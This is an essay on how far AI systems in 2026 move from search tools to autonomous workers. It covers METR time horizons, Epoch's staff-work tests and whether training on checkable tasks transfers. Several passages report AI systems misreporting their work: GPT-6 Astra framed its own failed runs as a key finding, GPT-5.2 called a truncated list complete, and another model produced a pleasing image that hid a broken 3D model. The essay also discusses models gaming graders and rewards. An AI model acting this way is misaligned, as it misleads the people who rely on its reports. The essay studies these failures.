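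As proofs get longer, the statement of the theorem may be the only part people can check themselves. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The nonprofit that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and had "full confidence" in it the next day.

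### The disputed enzymes

Biologists have no software that can check a claim about what an enzyme does the way Lean checks a proof. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Software can compare DNA with known sequences, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, and their function was still unknown in early October.

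It's also unclear how much of the discovery came from people. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

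If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents did the searching, but people supplied much of the direction. Settling this would require the full record of prompts and intermediate steps, not just the finished result.

### Is "search tool" the right name?

People set most of these problems, and the most secure results have very strong checkers. The AlphaProof Nexus researchers tested how much the other parts of their system matter. The full system combined a language model with a specialised prover and evolutionary search. In the simplest version, the model writes a proof in Lean, reads the error messages and tries again. This version could also prove all nine of the solved Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. The researchers credit both the checker's feedback and rapid improvement in the underlying models.

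A model that finds a proof in three hours must be very good at judging which steps are promising, because it can't search by just trying possibilities until one happens to work. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and there are 50 plausible choices at each one. That makes about 10^170 possible proofs, far too many for any computer to try.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong author djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with about a quarter of human results over the past decade. If the AI results were mostly counterexamples, they would be easier to dismiss as brute force, because a single example can disprove a general claim.

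Even a counterexample can contain a new idea. In May, OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the disproof's main technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. Aletheia wrote the mathematics for one paper using methods from a field that the project's human authors didn't know.

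So "search tool" is a fair description of how people used these models, since people set the problems, but it describes the models themselves poorly because their solutions weren't necessarily mechanical.

### Who asks the questions

There are some signs of AI systems choosing their own problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point.

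A project by Google DeepMind and Cambridge gives clearer evidence. Its system looked for patterns in the behaviour of Turing machines, which are very simple model computers. It then formed its own conjectures and used the proof assistant Lean to prove new rules for 11 machines, as *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) describes. But people had picked the class of machines and designed the system to look for a particular kind of pattern. The rules also didn't settle the main question of whether the 11 machines ever stop.

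Agents at the start-up Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry, into Lean. According to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company gave the agents a loose structure, and they found their own tasks within it. This is a step towards planning their own work, but the book had already determined what they had to prove.

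We can infer very little about how well AI would select problems from a 9.3% success rate on problems that people selected. Generations of mathematicians have already judged a famous open problem to be worth their time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the October papers in his own field and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him. That might reflect poor choices by the model, poor choices by OpenAI's staff or just one expert's interests.

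Mathematicians also choose problems for reasons beyond getting a correct answer. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, as saying that people pose problems largely because of the ideas they may find along the way. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, argued in an October lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. On that view, a research mathematician's job includes deciding which questions would teach the field something, and a proof checker can't check that decision.

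OpenAI's staff had to make decisions of this kind themselves, and those decisions drew much of the criticism. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medallists signed a letter warning that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without adding to understanding. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted had said it didn't approve of testing unreleased models on advanced problems. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work and that releasing over 700 files at once was "a demonstration of power".

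## How well do AI systems handle long and loosely specified work?

A task can be hard for an AI system because it is long, or because nobody has spelled out what to do. The software company's request to look after its performance for a year is hard in both ways. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 were hard only in the first way. People had struggled with some of them for decades, but had stated them precisely. Researchers know much more about how AI systems handle long tasks than loosely specified ones, mainly because a program can grade a precisely stated task, while people usually have to grade a loosely specified one.

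### Measuring length in human hours

The standard measure of length is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Professionals in software, machine learning or computer security attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (4 hours if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8). An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different human times, and the points where it crosses 50% and 80% are the agent's time horizons at those success rates.

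A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 16 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's idea of a 1,000-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems wouldn't count, because a thousand people could do them at once.

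Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached the top of the measurable range. It completed some tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, was only about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

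Both figures are rough. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The version of the test released in January (METR, 2026) has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person 8 hours or more, so a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

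Newer models are probably beyond that range. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this figure from an Anthropic index of general ability rather than measuring it on long tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

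The trend is clearer than any single figure. The original paper found that 50% horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a little more than tripling each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Commenters on the essay pointed out that growth in the 80% horizons hadn't sped up as clearly, and that some METR staff suspected noise in the 50% figures.

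Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal amounts of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. For these systems, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 2 minutes. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of about 50, so much of the growth between them came in this easier range, but the growth since then has been beyond it.

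### A constant risk of failure

Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this simple assumption fits METR's data reasonably well. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

The formula is the same as for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. In an essay for Forethought, Ord suggests that the pattern arises because a task consists of many steps and failure at any of them can end the attempt.

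With h = 16 hours, the agent has about a 4% chance of failing in each hour of human work. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. A 40-hour task is 2.5 half-lives long, so the agent completes it 18% of the time.

The reported 80% horizon of 4 hours is a bit shorter than the predicted 5. One difference of this size means little, but Ord has since given up the assumption for a better reason. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who allowed the risk of failure to change during a task. The formula becomes

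2^(−(t/h)^k)

where k = 1 gives the constant risk and a lower k means that the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and usually about 0.6. METR's own curve has a different shape again and fits the data slightly better. The table applies all three to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and draws METR's type of curve through the reported 4 hours at 80%.

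| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 18% |
| Falling risk, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 30% |
| METR's type of curve | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 29% |

The 99% column matters most to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but it is the least certain. Ord slightly prefers the falling-risk formula because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he considers the 99% horizons deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

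Hamilton's analysis also suggests that success rates fall more slowly with task length for people than for agents. For people, k is about 0.37. If a person and an agent both had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the person would complete about a quarter of 100-hour tasks and the agent about an eighth, but the person would do worse than the agent on very short tasks.

### Can agents repair their mistakes?

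The constant-risk formula treats a mistake as the end of the attempt, but real agents read error messages and try again. METR's figures already reflect the mistakes that current agents fix. If an agent with a 16-hour horizon learned to notice and fix three quarters of the mistakes that now make it fail, its horizon would rise to 64 hours, and its success rate on a 40-hour task would rise from 18% to 65%.

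That would lengthen the half-life but keep the same kind of curve. The shape changes if mistakes get easier to repair as the work goes on. For example, an agent writing a large program might make mistakes on Monday that no test can catch until the parts run together on Thursday. If it can then find and fix most of them, a long project is more likely to succeed than the formula implies.

But a falling risk doesn't prove that agents are repairing anything. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of failing each hour on half of its tasks and a 1% chance on the other half. The average risk in the first hour is 10.5%. After ten hours, the agent has failed at most of the difficult tasks, and the average hourly risk on the remaining tasks is 3%, even though the risk on each task hasn't changed.

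METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed in all six attempts on only one task in 64, on average. A 50% horizon therefore depends a lot on which tasks an agent can do at all, as well as on how often it makes mistakes.

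### What METR's tasks leave out

METR's standard tasks come with full instructions and a program that scores the result, so they test how well agents handle long work but barely test how well they handle loosely specified work. The original researchers gave the longer tasks a "messiness" score out of 16 for how closely they resembled real work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Even within that narrow range, agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it graded their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

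In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of other differences between its tasks and real work. No task involves dealing with other agents, and there are very few in which a single mistake is costly. He also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers, which matters because slow human times make the horizons look longer. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for an insider, since the people it hires know nothing about the project beforehand, and it compares these people to new employees or freelancers. According to Naam, an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster, which would cut a 16-hour task to under 2 hours.

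Time horizons also vary a lot between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that models' horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. At that ratio, an agent that could handle two hours of programming might have managed one to three minutes of clicking through a website.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

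Epoch AI tested models on loosely specified work that its own staff do. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models got an assignment but had to gather context and use tools themselves. Epoch graded the results by hand against a rubric of what it expects from an employee, and a score of 100% would mean it was fine to automate the task.

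*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of its rubric on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

One failure shows why automatic grading would have been difficult. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program that checked only whether the code ran and the percentages were correct would have accepted the report. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while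 an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six recent models that took the test in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

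The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious problem for an autonomous employee, which has to judge its own results. An agent that can't tell its report is worse than a colleague's has no reason to revise it, and more time won't help much.

The result calls for caution because it comes from a few tasks at one small research organisation, which also set the standard for judging the work. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If testers drop the tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the ones that remain.

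The share of work an AI saves can be much lower than its score, because someone has to check its output and fix the errors. Suppose a task takes an employee 8 hours and the rubric has 20 items. The employee needs 10 minutes to check each item in the AI's version and 40 minutes to fix each one that is wrong. At a score of 65%, there are 7 items to fix, and checking and fixing take 8 hours, so the AI saves no time. At 82%, they take about 5 hours and 45 minutes. At 100%, checking alone still takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, unless the employee trusts the AI enough to stop checking.

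### Paid projects, professional assignments and a shop

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Agents get the client's brief and files, and people compare the agents' work with the freelancer's. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' post, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. About 46% of the failures were below a professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. They are more useful as a warning that high benchmark scores don't guarantee success on real projects, because agents of that generation already scored highly on many programming and mathematics tests.

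OpenAI's GDPval also uses professional assignments. In the original 2025 version, professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. GDPval v2 is an internal OpenAI test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor while using 22% fewer output tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That is quick progress for a model update, but OpenAI built the test and was selling the model.

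More detailed assignments can change which model looks better. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 professional assignments with several steps, OpenAI reported that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about 5% of the cost. On a legal test where each assignment has a detailed brief and the work must meet every requirement, Astra's pass rate was more than twice Fable's. But Astra scored 17 points below Fable on Epoch's staff work. The tests differ in many ways, including who ran them, so how loosely the work was specified may not explain the whole reversal.

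Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user had in mind.

Running a business is even more loosely specified. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Nobody needed a rubric, because profit or loss was the measure of success. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. None of these decisions required long or technically difficult work. Later that year, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly avoided losses.

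| Test | What people specified in advance | Who or what graded it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Full instructions and a test of success | A program, with checks for cheating | About 16 hours at 50% success, 4 hours at 80% (spring 2026) |
| Epoch's staff work | A realistic assignment, with context left to find | Epoch, by hand | Best average 82%, no task at employee standard (November 2026) |
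| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | People, by comparison with a freelancer's work | 2.5% of projects for the best agent (2025 models) |
| GDPval v2 | A professional project | OpenAI's internal evaluation | 6.2 points above the previous model (November 2026) |
| Anthropic's shop | The goal of making a profit | The shop's accounts | A loss at first, better later (2025) |

### Ability, context, permission and trust

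Results from ordinary workplaces are harder to interpret, because an AI system can fail to do a job without lacking the ability. An agent asked to find out why a company's website is slow might fail because it can't access the server logs, but a brilliant engineer without them would fail too. An agent can also fail because it lacks context. Someone on the team may know that the slow page exists for one important customer, which an agent can't deduce from the code.

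A fair test therefore compares an AI system with a capable new employee who has the same files, tools and permissions. By that standard, Epoch's examples look mostly like failures of ability. GPT-6 Astra didn't need inside knowledge to see that its token limit had caused the missing answers, and Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the right style. The malformed files in the Remote Labor Index are harder to classify, since poor tools may have caused some of them.

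Naam had to make a similar adjustment when he compared benchmarks with AI companies' internal data. From the internal data, he estimates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools in the OpenAI figure. Benchmark scores suggest horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap may be because the companies' employees know their work well and can do in minutes what would take METR's contractors hours.

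In productivity experiments, people supply most of the context. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, even though they thought it had made them faster. Models have improved a great deal since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 did in eight. But that pilot compared two AI models on one fixed task, which was to make a script run faster, so it can't show how much AI helps in an ordinary job or how well it works alone.

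A company can have good reasons not to trust a capable system. Suppose a correct result is worth $500 and an unnoticed mistake costs $5,000. Leaving the agent unsupervised pays only if it succeeds more than 91% of the time. An agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% meets that standard only on tasks of up to about 2 hours under the constant-risk formula, or about 35 minutes if the risk falls as the task goes on (k = 0.6). If mistakes are obvious and cost nothing to undo, the same company could reasonably give it the 16-hour tasks and throw away the failures.

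This is why software has been relatively easy to delegate, and why better models don't automatically need less supervision. Chart-making at Epoch is an example of successful delegation. The model usually gets the chart right the first time, a person can quickly see if it didn't, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Nothing similar has happened yet with choosing the research question the chart is meant to answer.

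### How fast the gap is closing

If horizons keep doubling every 3.5 months, the 50% horizon would grow from 16 hours in spring 2026 to a working month of about 167 hours roughly a year later. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would take two years. The 80% horizon, which starts at 4 hours, would take between 19 months and just over three years to reach the same length. These projections apply to tasks that come with instructions and a scoring program, and they assume that the trend continues far beyond the lengths METR could measure reliably.

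Progress on looser work is quick but more uneven. Between October and November, the best Claude score in Epoch's test rose from 65% to 82%, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. Two rounds of a small test are too few to establish a trend. The last items on a rubric may also be the hardest, as Hong and colleagues point out, so the remaining 18 points could take longer than the month it took to gain 17.

METR's November update found the same split. It included tasks that need judgement, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and both tasks can be difficult for them even when short.

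How much this gap matters depends on whether AI improves at loosely specified work at the same rate from a lower starting point. A 40-fold gap is only about five doublings. If horizons for messy work doubled every four months, they would reach today's benchmark horizons in under two years, and dismissing AI because of today's failures would be a mistake. In METR's 2025 comparison of different fields, horizons for computer use were much shorter but growing at a similar rate, which supports the idea that AI can improve as fast from a lower starting point.

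Naam argues that the rates differ. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies, so the gap was widening. The data cover only a few months at one company, and the mix of tasks people give to AI may have changed as the models improved. If he is right, though, longer horizons on well-specified tasks would be weaker evidence each year that an AI system could hold a job.

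## Does training on checkable tasks improve work that cannot be checked automatically?

Much of the recent progress on well-specified tasks comes from training models on tasks that a program can grade. If this training also makes models better at work that no program can grade, AI companies could get most of the way from a search tool to an autonomous employee by adding more graded tasks. Otherwise, they need another way to teach judgement.

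AI researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the speed request, a developer might have the model make 16 separate attempts at speeding up a slow routine. A program tests and times each version, then gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and fast enough and 0 otherwise. The training software turns each reward into a score relative to the group. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular formula for this, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, each of them scores +1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. The software adjusts the model to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely, then moves on to another task.

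Every step in an attempt gets the same score, so the update also reinforces any unnecessary steps in a successful attempt. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all 16 fail 85% of the time, so developers need tasks that the model can already do occasionally.

A search tool uses a checker to choose among its answers, while training uses one to change the model. The trained model can then work without a checker, so its skills might carry over to work that has none.

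### Building an office to practise in

Mathematics problems often come with answers, but for office work the developer has to build a simulated workplace as well as a way to score the work. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data. The shop has over 2,500 records, including customers, orders, products and policies, and 23 tools for looking them up or changing them. Experts write the tasks, such as deciding whether a customer qualifies for a refund, and a scoring guide, or rubric, for each one. A rubric item might require the answer to point out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card.

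Each attempt runs in its own copy of the shop, so one attempt's refunds don't affect another's. When the model gives its final answer, a second model compares it with the rubric, and the reward is the share of rubric items the answer meets. An answer that meets 9 of 12 items gets 0.75. The model can therefore learn from partial successes long before it can do a whole task correctly.

The simulation includes some of the mess of real company data. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, but the search tool returned at most 10 results at a time. The model received 10 orders, the earliest from 18 November, and reported them as the complete list.

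*UI-Mate* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer screen, requires every practice task to have a starting state that the checker rejects and a finished state that it accepts. This catches broken checkers, but a checker that looks only for a file called "report" would still meet the requirement, so a second stage tests whether the checker captures what the instruction asks for.

### Anthropic's curve and Ord's reply

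In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that every capability it could measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Anthropic also looked for signs of research judgement. It picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would have done next. The best model's answer beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be just another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, but says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce it.

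The same month, Toby Ord replied that gains on checkable tasks carry over only partly to other skills, which may level off at a lower point. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures, but similarly warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Anthropic's figures fit both views. If judgement improved half as fast as coding, both curves would still go up. The figures also have weaknesses, some of which Anthropic points out. A Claude model judged both tests, and the second used only moments where the human choice had room for improvement. More importantly, we can't tell from the figures what caused the gains. Newer models may have better judgement because of training on checkable tasks, direct training on open-ended work, or a better starting model. Separating these causes would take an experiment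 that controls the training.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about what this training does even in mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that trained models remained limited by the abilities of the models they started from. The argument relies on giving the trained and original models very many attempts at each problem and counting the problems each solves at least once.

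Suppose the original model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set. It solves 2% of them in one attempt and 99% in 256 attempts. Training might raise the chance to 60% on 70% of the problems but reduce it to zero on the rest. The trained model then solves 42% in one attempt but only 70% in 256 attempts. If training usually has this effect, training on checkable tasks can bring out good judgement only where the original model already had some.

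*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that models learn to combine small steps they can already do into solutions they previously couldn't reach. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of getting all 40 right is about one in a trillion. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, that chance rises to 45%. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the original model would not have found the solution in any realistic number of attempts. For long tasks, the two sides may be describing the same change.

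Some experiments have found gains that remain when models are given many attempts at each problem. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a small model was trained only on logic puzzles, and the share of very hard mathematics problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. However, the model also learned from worked examples, and 32 attempts may be too few to show everything the original model could do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training can improve a model beyond its original abilities when the training problems suit what it can solve in many attempts.

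### From mathematics to conversation and writing

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the cleaner tests of transfer in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of the same small model with the same method on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the reward. One copy practised mathematics with an automatic checker. Another practised open-ended conversation, where a reward model scored each reply. A reward model is a separate model that learns from people's choices between answers to predict which they would prefer.

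| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

On one conversation test, mathematics training produced 45% of the gain that direct training did, and on the other it produced 71%. In a larger model, the shares were 43% and 59%. More checkable data didn't seem to help. A comparison model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the conversation tests. This is close to what Ord describes, where transfer is partial and levels off at a lower point.

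But the experiment probably favours direct training, because other AI models graded the conversations and may favour the same kinds of replies as the reward model. The grades also depend heavily on the judge. When Yin and colleagues switched to a stricter one, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9% after mathematics training and 21.9% after conversation training, though conversation training still scored higher. Writing a single pleasant reply is also very different from managing software for a year.

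The mathematics column is odd because conversation training helped almost as much as mathematics training, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. *When Domains Interact* (2026) similarly reports that a small model gained about 20 points in mathematics whichever of four subjects it was trained on, while its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed without direct training. If almost any training improves mathematics, the model probably already had much of the ability and just learned to use it. In that case, a gain in mathematics after unrelated training is weak evidence that a general skill has transferred.

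Older results were also mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that some were no better at other work. Models trained with rewards carried over more of their gains to other work than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

*R2-Write* (2026) compared open models with and without extended reasoning and found that reasoning improved creative writing, but much less than it improved mathematics. The study compares ways of using a model, so it can't isolate the effect of training. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that optimising a model to write without a reliable check tends to produce fluent but low-quality text.

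### Unfamiliar tools and longer tasks

An office job involves planning and using tools as well as conversation. After practice in the simulated computer shop, the open model GLM 4.6 went from passing 25.4% of new tasks there to passing 36.8%. It also gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, tested a model on work less similar to its training tasks. They trained another open model on 363 automatically graded office tasks, then tested it on repairing software, which none of the training tasks involved. The table shows their results alongside those of Liu and colleagues, who found that practice in one environment often damaged performance in others.

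| Practice | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | New office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Office tasks | Long tasks with other tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| Office tasks | Software repairs | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| A box-pushing puzzle | Online shopping | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| A box-pushing puzzle | Simulated household tasks | 25.8% | 20.5% |

The office-trained model seems to have picked up some useful habits. It ran formal tests in 73% of its software repairs, up from 38% before training, and its changes added about a quarter as many lines. In one task, which was to work out how often clicks on a homepage led to store visits, the trained model calculated the rates correctly. The original model divided the numbers the wrong way round, got rates above 100%, flagged these as strange and continued anyway.

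These habits would help an employee, but their cause is uncertain. The model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another AI model, before it practised with rewards. Ritchie and colleagues compare only the original model with the finished one, so the imitation could account for much of the gain. They ran the training once and didn't compare it with an equal amount of practice on software. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the value of such tasks.

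Liu and colleagues used a much smaller model and only four environments, but repeated each experiment three times. Practice on the puzzle raised success on it by 36 points. It did less harm elsewhere when the model had already seen examples from the other environments, and success at online shopping then fell from 38.3% to 34.0%. Adding irrelevant details to the practice puzzles also reduced the harm, leaving shopping success at 24.8% instead of 15.0%.

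Training on one task can also make a model worse at another. *OpenVisTool* (2026) reports that training on computer screens improved searching for details in images by 14.1 points. But training on image search lowered the score for recreating web pages from 42.0 to 21.6, probably because the model had learned to zoom in on small areas when it needed to see the whole page.

Varied practice may explain why Surge AI's models improved on other tasks while Meta's puzzle-trained models got worse. Model size may also matter, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell. Automatic graders scored nearly all of these tests, so the results mostly show transfer from one kind of checkable work to another.

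### Making more work checkable

AI companies need less transfer from checkable tasks if they can make open-ended work gradable, for example by writing rubrics for it. Rubric grading relies on the idea that a model can often recognise a good answer more easily than it can write one, which *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calls the generation-verification gap. But a rubric only rewards what its author thought to include. A reply to a customer might also meet nine of ten items and get a reward of 0.9, even if the item it missed was a ban on revealing another customer's address. The model may also learn to mention every item without doing any of them well.

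A reward model doesn't need a new rubric for every task, but training can make its errors worse. In the earlier example of a faulty checker, about five out of six accepted answers were wrong. Using such a poor judge in a search wastes money, but using it in training also teaches the model to produce more wrong answers that the judge will accept, because about five out of six rewards go to wrong answers.

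The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a freelance design project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no textures. A judge that looked only at the picture would have rewarded skill at generating images instead of skill at 3D modeling.

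User feedback comes from the people the work is for, but they mostly rate what they can see straight away. A manager may prefer a confident report that the software is running well to an accurate report that it has slowed down for unknown reasons. Training on those ratings would teach the model to sound confident.

Real-world results, such as a year's profit, are harder to fake but extremely slow. One pass through the computer shop's 1,000 training tasks, with 16 attempts at each, takes 16,000 attempts. If each result took three months, a company making one attempt at a time would need 4,000 years. Thousands of companies could make these attempts in parallel, but luck and other people's decisions would affect every result. Models can also game these rewards, for example by cutting maintenance this quarter, which raises costs in the next.

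### Do automatic grades match experts' decisions?

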